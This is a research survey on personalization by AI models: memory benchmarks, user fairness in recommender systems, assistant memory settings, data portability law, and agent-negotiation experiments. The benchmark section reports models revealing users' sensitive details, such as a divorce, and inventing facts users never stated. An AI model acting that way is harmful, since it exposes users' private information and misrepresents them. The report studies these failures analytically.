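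An assistant with no record of a user can't draw on irrelevant memories, but it can still be sycophantic. Without memory, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored only 26 out of 100 on questions about things the user had never said, because it often answered as if the user had said them.

### The over-personalization tax

Jiang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) propose in *PersonaMem-v3* that models have an "over-personalization tax", meaning that as they get better at using personal information, they may also use it where they shouldn't. The benchmark has 200 simulated users, each with a month of social media activity, averaging more than 4,000 events per user. GPT-5.5 added personal details, chats, messages and calendars. Some tasks test restraint, for example by checking whether an assistant mentions a user's interest in facial surgery when recommending a hotel.

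The researchers gave models the same history in different forms. In one version, the model saw the full history, about 400,000 tokens (pieces of words). In another, it saw only a memory of up to 4,096 tokens that it had written while reading that history. Higher scores are better:

| Task | GPT-5.5, full history | GPT-5.5, memory | Gemini 3.5 Flash, full history | Gemini 3.5 Flash, memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
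| Restraint, over three tasks | 75.4 | 71.0 | 57.0 | 69.9 |
| Personalized chatbot answers | 46.6 | 57.7 | 45.3 | 52.5 |
| Finding a vaguely remembered post | 48.8 | 6.2 | 39.4 | 25.9 |

Replacing the full history with the memory, a short summary, improved GPT-5.5's ordinary personalized answers but reduced its restraint, as the idea of a tax predicts. For Gemini, it improved both. The difference was largest when a user's history included a sensitive event, such as a divorce. Gemini revealed private information in 36.6% of these cases with the full history and 6.5% with the memory. Both models became much worse at finding a particular post, because the summary leaves out such details.

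Jiang and colleagues think GPT-5.5 uses anything in a tidy profile as if it were safe to mention, while Gemini is more easily distracted by the original events. When they put 40 sensitive posts alongside the memory, Gemini's restraint score fell by 5.5 points and GPT-5.5's by 2.5. When they swapped the models' memories, both models showed more restraint with the one GPT-5.5 had written, so Gemini's improvement did not come from omitting more of the sensitive facts from its own memory.

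Both versions in this comparison came from the same long record, so it doesn't show that users with more data get worse service than users with less. Removing the sensitive events from the full history comes closer to testing this, and it raised restraint by 5.6 points for GPT-5.5 and 2.0 for Gemini. Adding 40 ordinary posts to the memory changed the scores by half a point or less. A record's content therefore seems to matter more than its length, although a longer record is more likely to include sensitive events such as a divorce or an illness.

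Long records also contain more preferences that have expired. In tests of whether GPT-5.5 noticed that a preference had expired, it still relied on that preference 26% of the time with its own memory and 51% of the time with Mem0, a system that retrieves separate stored facts. A stored fact about planning a cruise can match a question about holidays long after the cruise is over.

An assistant can therefore answer some requests worse for users it has a lot of data on than for users it has none on. Whether users with more data are worse off overall depends on how often their requests call for personal information. Neither benchmark measures how often that happens, because the researchers chose the mix of tasks.

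### What human raters preferred

Language models assigned many of these scores, so it matters whether people agree with them. Zhang, Liu and August (2026), in *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization*, used 550 real chatbot conversations from 50 users. Models drew conclusions about each user, decided which conclusions mattered for a new request, and wrote a personalized answer. Human raters checked each step.

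The raters scored 54.6% of the personalized answers as equal to or worse than a generic answer to the same request. Even the best models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored only slightly above neutral on average, although they received only facts that most of the raters had considered relevant. When the models judged relevance themselves, they marked 40% to 60% of the facts as relevant, while each rater marked about 20%.

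Every model that Zhang and colleagues used as a judge rated the personalized answers more highly than people did. The best judge's ratings correlated with people's at about 0.37. The human raters' scores correlated with one another at only 0.325, so much of the disagreement may be a matter of taste. Several judges also gave higher scores to answers that openly mentioned a fact about the user, as in "Given your interest in machine learning", but these mentions made almost no difference to the human raters. LaMP-QA also relies on a model as judge, so the gains measured on it may be larger than users would notice.

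The raters were judging for other people and could only guess what each user would have wanted. The users had never made the requests, which came from a separate collection. A user might value a detail that a rater finds pointless, or dislike one that a rater finds thoughtful. The study is good evidence that personalized answers often fail to impress other people, but only indirect evidence of how faithfully those answers represent the user.

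Its findings about the conclusions models draw are especially relevant to people with little data. Among the conclusions raters were unsure about, 54% were overgeneralized from narrow evidence, as when a model inferred from one translation request that a user was learning French. Another 16% came from confusing the content of a task with facts about the user. For example, a model credited a user with five years of marketing experience that came from a fictional cover letter. A long record offers more chances to correct such errors, but after three conversations, a mistaken conclusion might be most of the information an assistant has about the user.

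Many of these errors seem fixable. Zhang and colleagues trained a small program to flag poorly supported conclusions and had the original model revise them. In a test with 250 conclusions, the share that people accepted rose from 58% to over 90%.

### Who the tests leave out

All four of these studies chose people or records with a fair amount of history:

| Study | Users | Amount of history |
|---|---|---|
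| Yang and colleagues | Shoppers on one platform | At least five interactions every day for 30 days |
| Jiang and colleagues | Simulated users based on social media records | "Enough history", with over 4,000 events on average |
| Hu and colleagues | 20 speakers from a set of long-running conversations | Many sessions |
| Zhang and colleagues | Users of a public chatbot | At least three conversations and 15 turns |

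Yang and colleagues report that models were right 23.4% of the time for the least active tenth of their shoppers and 23.6% for the most active tenth. Even the least active shoppers used an app at least five times every day, so they were not short of data. The result shows only that differences in activity among heavy users hardly affected accuracy.

Researchers have practical reasons for leaving out light users. They can't check an assistant's pick against a purchase if the person hasn't bought anything, and they need a long history to test shorter versions of it. But shortening a heavy user's history is a poor way to test how well assistants serve people who have little data to begin with.

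A history shortened for a test can be more useful than one that is short because the user is new. Yang and colleagues selected the six records that were so useful with clear queries, rather than taking the shopper's first six. They chose records from the same product category as the query where possible, and ranked purchases ahead of products she had only viewed. A new shopper looking for a moisturizer may have only six records about shoes, which leaves no relevant ones to select.

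Light users may also want different things than heavy users do, so a prior learned from heavy users can fit them poorly. A benchmark of only heavy users can't detect this, no matter how much of their history researchers remove, because the prior still suits those users.

Simulated users have a similar weakness. The dataset behind Jiang and colleagues' benchmark protects privacy by pooling the records of about ten real people with similar interests and drawing artificial histories from the pool. This probably makes atypical users rarer, because one person's unusual tastes get mixed with other people's. When a language model also fills in the user's personality and messages, an assistant built on a similar model may predict that user more easily than it would a real person. There is also no real person who can judge whether the assistant represented the user accurately.

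Even so, tests on users with a lot of data can show what a model does when it lacks a particular fact. Jiang and colleagues included small tasks that required personal information the user had never given. With the full history, GPT-5.5 scored 89% on these tasks and Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 47%. A model that makes up missing facts about a heavy user will probably also do so for a new user, about whom it knows less.

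Researchers could directly test how well assistants serve new users by recruiting people who have just started using one. Each person would make her own requests and compare personalized answers with generic ones, without knowing which was which. The test would not require a long history, because she could judge the answers herself.

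## Active and occasional users of deployed systems, and who accumulates data

Recommender systems, which suggest products, films and songs, have served both heavy and occasional users for decades, so their data includes many people whom assistant benchmarks leave out. In most of these datasets, active users get better recommendations, but it is less clear that this is because the system has more information about them. Whether today's assistants repeat the pattern also depends on who builds up a long history with them, and default settings and privacy choices partly determine that.

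### The gap between active and occasional shoppers

In *User-oriented Fairness in Recommendation*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2021) measured the gap using Amazon records from 1996 to 2014 for beauty, grocery and health products. Most shoppers had short histories. Among the 14,681 grocery shoppers, only 21% had ten or more items in the training data, and fewer than 3% had thirty or more.

Li and colleagues labelled the top 5% of shoppers "advantaged" and the rest "disadvantaged", ranking them separately by number of purchases, total spending, and the price of their most expensive purchase. They then trained four recommenders and tested whether each could pick out a shopper's held-back purchases when these were mixed with 100 random products the shopper had never bought. These are the scores on groceries for one recommender, a neural network called NeuMF. The measure, NDCG, is higher when the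 real purchases appear nearer the top of the list, with a maximum of 100.

| Top 5% chosen by | Top 5% | Everyone else | Top 5% after re-ranking | Everyone else after re-ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of purchases | 68.3 | 36.1 | 50.0 | 39.2 |
| Total spending | 64.0 | 36.6 | 41.6 | 39.7 |
| Most expensive purchase | 51.5 | 38.1 | 38.8 | 39.0 |

Before re-ranking, the recommender scored almost twice as high for the shoppers with the most purchases as for everyone else. The gap was smaller when the top group consisted of people who had once bought something expensive, probably because one expensive purchase is a poor indicator of how much data a person has generated.

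The gap looks even larger on another measure, F1, at 36.0 against 12.5, but some of that comes from how F1 is calculated. F1 combines the share of the ten recommendations that the shopper bought with the share of her held-back purchases that made the list. If she has only one held-back purchase, at least nine of the ten recommendations must be misses, so her score can't exceed 18. With five held-back purchases, it can reach 67. The researchers held back a tenth of the data for testing, which would be about one item for most of these shoppers. NDCG has no such ceiling, so it is better evidence that a gap exists.

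### Closing the gap by re-ranking

Li and colleagues then tried to narrow the gap without retraining the recommender. For each user i, the recommender supplies a list of candidate items, with a score Sᵢⱼ for how much it expects the user to like item j. The re-ranking method sets Wᵢⱼ to 1 if item j goes into the user's final list and to 0 if it doesn't. It picks the same number of items for everyone, and chooses them to

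maximize Σᵢ Σⱼ Wᵢⱼ Sᵢⱼ, subject to |M(active) − M(others)| ≤ ε.

M is the average quality of a group's recommendations, and ε (epsilon) is the largest difference in M between the two groups that the designer will accept. At ε = 0, the two groups must get equally good recommendations on average.

When Li and colleagues split shoppers by number of purchases, re-ranking reduced the gap between active and occasional shoppers from 32 points to 11. Active shoppers' score fell by 18 points, and occasional shoppers' score rose by three. The average over all shoppers rose slightly, from 38.9 to 40.1, because occasional shoppers are the large majority. With ε set to 0, active shoppers scored below the others on this measure.

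It's hard to see why anyone would want a personal agent to make active shoppers' lists worse. One shopper's list takes nothing away from another's, so this would not free up anything for occasional shoppers. If the method can find better items for occasional shoppers, it can do so without changing anyone else's list.

Another problem, according to Rahmani, Naghiaei and colleagues (2022) in *Experiments on Generalizability of User-Oriented Fairness in Recommender Systems*, is that the method's re-ranking step finds those better items by assuming access to each item's true relevance, which a working system would not have. When they repeated the experiment with relevance estimated from the training data, the gap shrank by 42% on average and overall accuracy rose by about 4%.

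### Where the gap disappears

Rahmani and colleagues used eight datasets, from film ratings to restaurant check-ins, and six recommenders. They grouped users in two ways. One compared the most active 5% with everyone else, as Li and colleagues had done. The other compared the 20% of users with the most popular items in their histories with everyone else. One of the six recommenders, MostPop, has no personal data at all and simply recommends the most popular items. These are the scores on the review site Epinions and the music service Last.fm, out of 100, with the favoured group first:

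| Dataset and grouping | MostPop | NeuMF |
|---|---|---|
| Epinions, by activity | 5.7 and 2.9 | 8.7 and 4.3 |
| Epinions, by popular items | 4.7 and 2.6 | 6.6 and 4.0 |
| Last.fm, by activity | 3.2 and 3.0 | 3.9 and 4.2 |
| Last.fm, by popular items | 5.6 and 2.3 | 6.8 and 3.5 |

On Epinions, MostPop served active users about twice as well as everyone else, although it uses no personal data. Averaged over all eight datasets, it had the largest gap between the two groups of any of the six recommenders. Active users probably have more of the popular items in their histories, and more held-back items that any list of recommendations could match. Personal data did improve results on Epinions, where NeuMF beat MostPop by 3.0 points for active users and 1.4 points for the others, but much of the gap was already there without personalization.

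On Last.fm, the activity gap vanished, and with NeuMF it slightly reversed. Rahmani and colleagues suggest that this is because Last.fm users had more interactions on average, but their own counts show slightly more for Epinions users. A more likely reason is that the two groups on Last.fm had similar amounts of data. By the same counts, "active" listeners averaged about 27 items and the others 24, compared with 91 and 24 on Epinions. The listeners with the most popular items had longer records, with 33 items against 22, so the gap found with that grouping could reflect record length as well as taste. Foursquare, a location-sharing service, also showed little sign of an activity gap, although active users there had about twice as many items as the others.

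### How active users shape what a recommender learns

Most recommenders learn from a shared pool of all their users' records. They assume that people who agreed in the past will agree again, so the users who contribute most of the records have the most influence on the recommendations.

Xuan, Sanderson and colleagues (2023), in *On User-side Fairness in Negative Sampling for Recommender Systems*, split users into four equal groups by activity. In three datasets, the most active quarter supplied over half of the data, including one from a book-rating site where that quarter supplied 80% and the least active quarter 3%. In these datasets, the most active quarter got recommendations up to 60% better than average, and the other three quarters got worse recommendations than average. On Pinterest, where the most active quarter supplied 35% of the data, all four groups got about equally good recommendations.

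Xuan and colleagues conclude that imbalance in the data causes the disparity. But short records could also cause it directly. The Pinterest data are evenly spread, so no one there has a much shorter record than anyone else, and the result would look the same under either explanation.

Their main experiment shows how an ordinary technical choice can favour active users. A recommender learns by comparing items a user chose with items picked from everything she hasn't touched, which are called negatives even though she has never rejected most of them. Using 16 negatives for each chosen item instead of one usually improved average accuracy. The most active quarter of users always gained, but the least active quarter often gained little or got worse recommendations, which a developer who looked only at average accuracy would have missed. Some negatives are things a user would have liked but hasn't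 come across, and a person with five recorded choices has little other data to offset those mistakes.

The remedy is to train with a different number of negative examples for each group. On Amazon beauty products, one of the recommenders learned best with one negative example per item for the least active quarter of users, two for the next quarter, and 16 for the most active half. Compared with using 16 for everyone, varying the number by group raised the least active group's recall (the share of their held-back items that the recommender found) by 2% to 6% across three datasets. Overall accuracy also rose, but most of the gap between the groups remained.

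Han, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *In-processing User Constrained Dominant Sets for User-Oriented Fairness in Recommender Systems*, also attribute the gap between active and occasional users to training, and argue that re-ranking the output cannot remove the cause. For each occasional user, their method finds active users who chose some of the same items and pulls the system's representation of the occasional user toward theirs, which is a form of shrinkage. They report that this narrows the gap and improves overall accuracy. If someone has only a few purchases, the match may depend on one or two shared items, and a person with unusual tastes could get recommendations that suit someone else.

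### What the records cannot separate

Suppose a grocery recommender works poorly for a man who has made only six purchases. It may have too little data about him, or his tastes may be hard to predict even from sixty purchases. Or the system, and perhaps the shop's stock, may suit customers who buy a lot, so that a new customer who resembled them would get good recommendations from the first day. More data would solve the first problem but might help only slowly with the second, and it could do little about the third if the shop doesn't sell what he wants.

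Comparisons of active and occasional users mix these causes. If researchers deleted most of an active user's record and accuracy stayed higher than for people whose records were short to begin with, the remaining difference would have to come from something other than record length, such as taste or the catalogue. MostPop's results suggest that this difference can be large.

Good recommendations can also make users more active. People who like what they see come back, and people who don't may leave after a few visits. Amazon's records would then show active users getting good recommendations even if the amount of data made no difference to their quality.

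The records also exclude many of the newest users. The Amazon datasets contain only people with at least five recorded items, so they provide no evidence about a person's first purchase. Long records are sometimes a disadvantage. Xuan and colleagues cite a study by Ji and colleagues in which users with many past interactions got relatively poor recommendations, while those with more recent interactions got better ones. This would fit with people's tastes changing over time.

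Language models weaken one of these causes because they have learned about products from text. Their starting assumptions have biases of their own, but no longer come mainly from the platform's heavy customers. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agents Enable User-Governed Personalization Beyond Platform Boundaries*, argue that this general knowledge partly makes up for a missing history. In the shopping test by Yang and colleagues, language models depended much less on personal records than a trained recommender did.

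### Which assistants remember, and for whom

A recommender collects data whenever someone uses it. An assistant's record of a user depends much more on settings, subscription plan and region, and the rules have changed quickly.

At first, paying users got the longest memories. OpenAI said in a June 2025 update to *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* (2024) that free users would get a "lightweight" memory with short-term continuity, while subscribers would get a longer-term understanding. A year later, OpenAI released its new background memory to paying users in the United States and said free users would follow within weeks. According to Engadget's *ChatGPT's memory is getting better, especially if you're on the free tier*, this was the first time free accounts would get memories made this way. Memory in Anthropic's assistant Claude also started as a paid feature and, according to Syracuse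 University, reached free users in March 2026.

Vonk (2026), in *Which AI assistant?*, a blogger's comparison, checked the makers' help pages in September 2026. Together with the companies' own pages, it gives this picture of personal accounts:

| Assistant | Memory of earlier chats | Connections to email and files |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Free, but limited without a subscription | Depend on the app, plan and region |
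| Claude | Free and on by default; searching old chats requires a paid plan | Standard connections are free |
| Gemini | Free for adults who let Google save their activity | Free, but off until the user turns them on |
| Perplexity | Free; a self-improving version is only on the Max plan | Gmail, Drive and Dropbox require a paid plan |
| Grok | Available | Open to all users |

Vonk found that ChatGPT also allows longer standing instructions on paid plans, with a limit of 5,000 characters compared with 1,500 on the free plan. The extra space probably matters little for fidelity, since 1,500 characters is already several times the length of the prompts people wrote in Ellis and Huang's experiment. Access to old conversations could matter more. According to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*, subscribers can have Claude search their earlier chats for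 details that a condensed memory might leave out, such as the name of a hotel.

Default settings may now matter more than price in determining who accumulates data. Claude builds a memory for everyone on a personal plan who doesn't turn it off. Google keeps Gemini's connections to other apps off until the user turns them on, but saves adults' Gemini activity by default, according to its help page. Someone who never opens the settings would therefore accumulate a lot of data on Claude just by talking to it, while Gemini would still lack access to her email.

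Where people live and work also affects how much of their data an assistant can use. In 2025, ChatGPT began drawing on past chats automatically for people outside Europe who already had memory turned on, but European users first had to respond to a prompt, according to The Decoder (2025). Google extended Personal Intelligence's connections to Gmail and Photos to free users in the United States, but only for personal accounts (*Bringing the power of Personal Intelligence to more people*, 2026), so people can't connect a work or school email account this way, however long its history.

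OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* says that if someone turns memory on after a period without it, ChatGPT may create memories from old chats still in her history. A free user who has kept two years of conversations could therefore quickly catch up with users who had memory on from the start.

### Lacking data and withholding it

An agent may have little data about a person because little usable data is available or because the person has decided not to share it. The first group includes new users, people who seldom go online, and people whose employers control their accounts. People in the second group turn memory off, refuse to connect their email, or hold certain conversations in temporary chats that leave no memory.

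People who lack data and people who withhold it need different things from an agent. The agent can ask the first group a few good questions or offer to import a record from elsewhere. Repeated questions would annoy the second group, and guessing the missing facts from other clues would override their choice to withhold them. They have one advantage, because they know what they have held back and can supply a single fact when a task requires it.

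Many people withhold information about only some subjects. Suppose a man uses temporary chats for his health and debts but ordinary ones for cooking and work. His assistant has a long record and may seem to represent him well, but it could still book a holiday he can't afford. It might also infer that he has no money worries because he hasn't mentioned any in his ordinary chats. It would serve him better if it treated his health and finances as unknown.

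Companies also withhold data on the user's behalf. By default, Claude does not remember health, race, religious beliefs, politics, gender identity and similar subjects. Users can change this, except for some information such as criminal history and immigration status. Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* gives the example of a user who wants Claude to consider their gluten allergy when it suggests recipes.

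This default protects people from an assistant that brings up an illness at the wrong moment, a risk confirmed by the tests of over-personalization. But it affects some people's errands much more than others'. It makes no difference to someone with no dietary restrictions, while someone who eats halal food or can't climb stairs has to repeat the fact or change the setting. These are often the facts that set a person apart from the average user. Anthropic says that Claude shows a notice the first time it declines to save such a memory, so these users at least find out that the setting exists, though changing it doesn't recover what they said before.

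There is little evidence about which groups of people have short records. Xuan and colleagues suggest that inactive users may include many elderly people and people on low incomes, who have less access to digital services, but they did not test this. Paid features could widen a gap by income, although so much memory is now free that subscribers may have only a small advantage on simple errands. Language could also matter, because a company may release a feature in some countries long before others.

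People's attitudes to privacy don't reliably predict what they share. Wang and colleagues point to surveys in which most internet users worry about how companies collect and use their data. If they all acted on that worry, most people would choose to share little data. But *Puda* (Maeda, Asai and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which even privacy-conscious people disclosed sensitive information inadvertently. A long record therefore doesn't prove that the person it describes is happy for an agent to use it.

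### Taking a record from one company to another

A person with little data on one service may have years of it on another. Wang and colleagues argue that only the person can bring these records together. Amazon has her purchases and Google has her searches, but neither has much reason to share its data with the other. No company can see most of what she does offline, or her reasons for what she does. A search for laptops looks the same whether she wants one for work or as a present. She can download her data from each service, give it to an agent and tell the agent what the records leave out.

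In one study, 15 people downloaded their records from Amazon, Google and the social network X, and had agents running on Claude analyse them. In one test, the agent was given a year of a person's Amazon activity and had to rank what that person bought over the next three months against 40 other products. Adding the person's Google searches and YouTube history raised the share of cases in which the agent ranked a real purchase in the top five from 86.6% to 90.0%.

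In the other test, the agent recommended YouTube videos, and participants judged them without knowing which data it had used. They wanted to watch 53% of the videos when the agent used YouTube data alone and 62% when it also used data from the other services. Most of the improvement came from videos outside their usual viewing, where the share rose from 45% to 58%, compared with a rise from 62% to 65% for videos similar to what they already watched. Data from elsewhere seems to help most where the service's own record is least informative, which is encouraging for people who are new to a service.

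However, the participants already used YouTube or Amazon, and all of them had records worth exporting. The 351 shopping cases came from only 15 people, often from overlapping periods of their lives, so they provide less evidence than 351 independent cases would. The alternative products were sampled from related categories rather than from products the shopper had considered, which makes the right answer easier to spot.

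Wang and colleagues claim that among those using the same model, whoever has more complete data about a person will personalize better. In some tests, language models did slightly worse with 240 shopping records than with 60, which is evidence against this as a general rule. The experiment by Wang and colleagues supports a narrower claim, that a second source can fill gaps in the first.

Wang and colleagues also consider several objections. Downloads take many steps and produce large files in different formats, and paying an AI company to process years of history can be expensive. The company would also see more of the person's life than any single platform did. They reply that these problems are temporary and that better tools and models running on people's own devices will solve them. They may be right, but for now the people best able to export their data are those with technical skill,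 a capable agent and plenty of data, so exporting could widen the gap between them and people who have little data anywhere.

Switching between assistants is becoming easier. Claude can import memories from other assistants and export its own, although Anthropic calls the feature experimental. Engadget's *Anthropic brings memory to Claude's free plan* reports that the company simplified importing the same day it gave free users memory. These changes make users with long records less tied to one provider.

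#### What the law provides

Article 20 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation gives people the right to obtain their personal data in a "structured, commonly used and machine-readable format" and to pass it to another company. The right applies to data they provided, so it doesn't clearly extend to conclusions a company has drawn about them. Wang and colleagues explain that the EU's Data Act has also covered data from connected devices, such as household appliances, since September 2025.

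The Digital Markets Act requires the largest platforms to get a user's consent before combining her personal data across their main services. In April 2025, the European Commission fined Meta €200 million for getting around this requirement by making people either consent or pay.

These laws give people access to their records and some control over them, but they can't help someone who has no data. They also don't require the new company to make good use of the records, and Wang and colleagues note that platforms have the incentive and the resources to comply minimally.

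### Sharing a summary instead of the record

People who withhold data might agree to share a less revealing version of it. Puda, a system that Maeda and colleagues built mainly at the Japanese technology company SoftBank, records browsing across websites and offers an outside agent one of three versions. The most detailed version lists the visited pages with summaries, the next is a set of keywords, and the most private contains only categories chosen from a fixed list of up to 810. Because the list is fixed, the most private version can't contain an unexpected detail such as the name of a clinic.

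In one test, eight people in Japan played 20 fictional characters, such as an 18-year-old K-pop fan, and browsed as each character would. An AI travel planner then proposed trips, and a language model scored the plans from 1 to 5 on how well they matched the character's interests, how fresh the ideas were and how well the planner justified them.

| What the planner had | Average score | Share of the full-history score |
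|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.28 | 53% |
| Name, age, date of birth, gender and address | 3.30 | 76% |
| And the most detailed categories | 4.20 | 97% |
| And the best set of keywords | 4.27 | 99% |
| And the full browsing history | 4.32 | 100% |

In Maeda and colleagues' study, full history added 1.02 points to the score from the basic profile, which every version of the shared data included. Categories added 0.90 points, or 88% as much, which is a good result for such a coarse summary. With only the 26 broadest categories, the gain fell to 42% of that from full history. Maeda and colleagues emphasize that categories preserved 97.2% of the total score with full history, but the comparison of gains is fairer because a planner with no data already got 53% of that total.

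The test had no real travellers. The characters browsed only to complete assigned tasks on set interests, which a list of categories can capture easily. The judge was the same model that powered the planner, and it was given the full browsing history, so it could score a plan higher for repeating that history. Its scores correlated at only about 0.5 with the average scores of eight human raters.

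The privacy gain is also smaller than it may appear. Even the most private version included the person's name, date of birth and address. The sorting is designed to happen on a device or server that the user controls, but in the test an OpenAI cloud model chose the categories based on the detailed history.

Categories suit tasks like suggesting a destination, where knowing that someone likes hot springs and golf may be enough. They would help much less with choosing the flight to Lisbon, because an agent can't infer from an interest in travel how much a person would pay to avoid a night in an airport. A fixed list also omits any interest its makers didn't think of, so it probably leaves out more about atypical users than about others.

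## Experiments in which agents bargain for people

A shopper can ignore a bad recommendation, but an agent that negotiates for her may close a deal before she sees it, and the other side may profit from the agent's mistakes. Researchers have recently let AI agents bargain over used cars, rental contracts and people's own belongings. They found clear differences in what people got, but they mostly tested the effects of better models and instructions, and tested the effect of personal data much less.

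### How a wrong guess becomes a worse deal

A seller's *reservation value* is the lowest price she would accept, and her *surplus* is how far the sale price exceeds it. Suppose a woman would sell her old bicycle for no less than $40. The most that buyers would pay is spread evenly between $0 and $100, and her agent names one price to one buyer. The price that gives her the highest expected surplus is $70. Three in ten buyers would accept it, and a sale would give her a surplus of $30, so her expected surplus is $9.

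If the agent wrongly assumes a typical limit of $20, it will ask for $60, and her expected gain falls to $8. If it assumes she would give the bicycle away, it will ask for $50, and her expected gain falls to $5. Doubling the error from $20 to $40 therefore raises her expected loss from $1 to $4. Because the loss grows with the square of the error, small errors make little difference, and people whose limits are far from the prior lose the most.

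Guessing too high costs her just as much. An agent that assumes a limit of $60 will ask for $80, and her expected gain is again $8. Here she loses money because buyers walk away, and she may never hear about those buyers.

### A market run by agents

For Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), 69 employees in the company's San Francisco office let AI agents trade their belongings for a week in December 2025. Claude first interviewed each person for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how they wanted their agent to negotiate. The researchers wrote each agent's instructions from these answers and gave everyone a budget of $100. The agents then posted listings, haggled and closed deals on Slack without checking with anyone.

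The researchers ran four copies of the market at the same time. In two of them, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, which was then Anthropic's most advanced model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model, instead. Only one market, an all-Opus one, was real, and participants didn't find out which until they had answered a survey about all four. In the real market, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, and people met afterward to exchange the goods.

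Each person's interview and belongings were the same in every market, so the researchers could estimate what changed when a person had the better model:

| Outcome | Effect of having Opus instead of Haiku | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Deals completed per person | 2.07 more | 0.001 |
| Chance that a listed item sold | 6.6 points higher | 0.057 |
| Price received as a seller | $2.68 higher | 0.030 |
| Price paid as a buyer | $2.45 lower | 0.015 |
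| Satisfaction with a deal, from 1 to 7 | 0.22 higher | 0.378 |

The p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the model had no effect. The price effects are substantial given that the average item sold for about $20, but Anthropic cautions that the estimates may be too high if Opus agents were also better at finding good opportunities.

In one case, an Opus agent sold a broken folding bike for $65, while a Haiku agent sold it to the same buyer for $38. The higher price gave the seller $27 more at the buyer's expense, whereas an additional deal can leave both people better off.

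#### Whether people noticed

Participants rated the fairness of deals from 1 (unfair to one party) to 7 (unfair to the other). Deals made by Opus agents averaged 4.05 and those made by Haiku agents 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 ranked their Opus results higher and 11 ranked their Haiku results higher. Anthropic concludes that people with weaker agents didn't notice their disadvantage. Ellis and Huang's subjects also struggled to tell which of their two agents represented them better.

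The evidence that people failed to notice is weaker than the evidence that they got worse prices. With only 28 people, at least 20 would have had to prefer the Opus results to rule out chance by the usual standard, so a real but modest preference could easily have gone undetected. Some people may also have noticed and not cared, because they were spending a $100 gift from their employer and a few dollars made little difference. They might examine a deal more closely if it involved a larger expense, such as their rent.

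Still, people outside an experiment would find it harder to notice the difference. These participants could compare four results for the same belongings, but someone who sells a bike for $38 in an ordinary market never finds out that another agent could have got $65.

#### A snowboard he already owned

In one obvious mistake, an agent bought a man exactly the same snowboard he already owned. Anthropic points out that the agents had little information because the interviews were short and didn't always bring out much detail.

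The purchase matched his past behaviour perfectly, because he had once chosen that very snowboard. The agent inferred his taste correctly but lacked one fact about his situation. More evidence about his taste would only have made it more confident in the same purchase, while asking him a single question before the deal would have prevented it. A long purchase history might also have helped, but only if the agent could distinguish things people usually buy again within a week, such as milk, from things they usually don't replace after a year, such as snowboards.

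#### Trading books after a five-minute chat

The sequel, Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), gives more direct evidence that missing information affects what people get. Employees in six offices each brought a book to give away and told Claude in a short chat what they liked to read. Their agents then traded the books. Participants also ranked ten books, and the agents' rankings agreed with theirs on 61% of pairs of books, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

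The agents traded well, and the market fell short mostly because the agents lacked information about their participants. This suggests that knowing people better would have improved the results more than better haggling. But every agent had a similarly short chat with its participant, so we can't tell from this finding how much worse a person does when their agent has little data and other people's agents have long records.

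The researchers also reran the trading many times with different models and instructions. The choice of model affected negotiating outcomes more than the instructions did.

### Skill at instructing an agent

Two people who want the same thing can get different results because one is better at telling an agent how to get it. In *Agentic Interactions* (2026), Imas, Lee and Misra call this skill *machine fluency*. They had people write instructions for agents that would negotiate over a used Toyota Camry. The seller could trade the car in for $18,000 and the buyer could get one from a dealer for $22,000, so a deal gave them $4,000 to divide. Without a deal, neither gained anything.

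Each participant wrote instructions for both a buyer and a seller, and could test the agents as often as they liked before submitting the final instructions. Participants earned a larger bonus if their agents captured more of the $4,000, so they all had the same goal, and the agents didn't need any personal data to represent them faithfully.

Results still depended on who had written the instructions. Participants' individual characteristics explained about 17% of the variation in outcomes, and a numerical representation of the instructions' text explained 63%. A participant's gender and personality traits predicted how well their agent did, although the agent had no information about either. Some of these patterns were the reverse of those among people who negotiated for themselves. Delegating did not even out people's results, which varied at least as much between agents as between human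 negotiators.

The difference between 17% and 63% suggests that much of what made instructions effective had little to do with the traits Imas and colleagues measured. Training or a better interface might therefore help people who write poor instructions, whatever their personality.

#### Why the experiments disagree

Better models made little difference in the car negotiations, but in Project Deal the model mattered and the instructions didn't seem to. Some employees had asked their agents to bargain aggressively. These agents sold items for about $6 more, but the employees had also asked for prices about $26 higher in their interviews. After the researchers accounted for this, the advantage was about $1 and statistically indistinguishable from zero. Aggressive sellers weren't significantly more likely to sell their items either, and aggressive buyers didn't pay less.

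Anthropic acknowledges that this is somewhat in tension with the findings on machine fluency. One likely reason is that people instructed their agents differently. Imas and colleagues asked participants to write a whole strategy for the agent, which takes skill. In Project Deal, people only had to answer Claude's questions. If that explains the difference, an agent that interviews its principal could remove much of the disadvantage of writing prompts poorly.

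The tasks also differed. In the car negotiation, agents bargained over one price within a known range, so a stronger model may have had little to add to a good strategy. In Project Deal, agents had to find trading partners among hundreds of listings and decide what to pursue, and a better model probably helps most with that kind of work.

#### Friendly and forceful agents

A much larger experiment found that instructions about manner do matter. For *Advancing AI Negotiations*, Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues (2025) ran a competition in which 278 people from more than 40 countries wrote prompts for negotiating agents. The agents conducted 180,098 negotiations over furniture sales, rental contracts and job offers. A language model scored every prompt for warmth (such as friendliness and sympathy) and dominance (such as firmness and self-interest).

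Warm agents did better overall because they reached more deals. When they reached one, they earned fewer points than colder agents in the rental and job negotiations. Dominant agents got better terms when they reached a deal, but were more likely to end up without one. Both effects could also have been present in Project Deal, but its sample of 69 people may have been too small to detect them.

Which manner is better depends on the principal's circumstances. Someone who has to leave her flat on Friday should probably prefer a warm agent that is likely to find her another flat, while someone who can stay for another year can risk losing a few deals. The competition's instructions specified how to score each outcome, but a personal agent has to find out how much its principal would mind ending without a deal. Personal data could matter a great deal here, though the agent might need only one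 sentence from the principal.

### How much to leave to the agent

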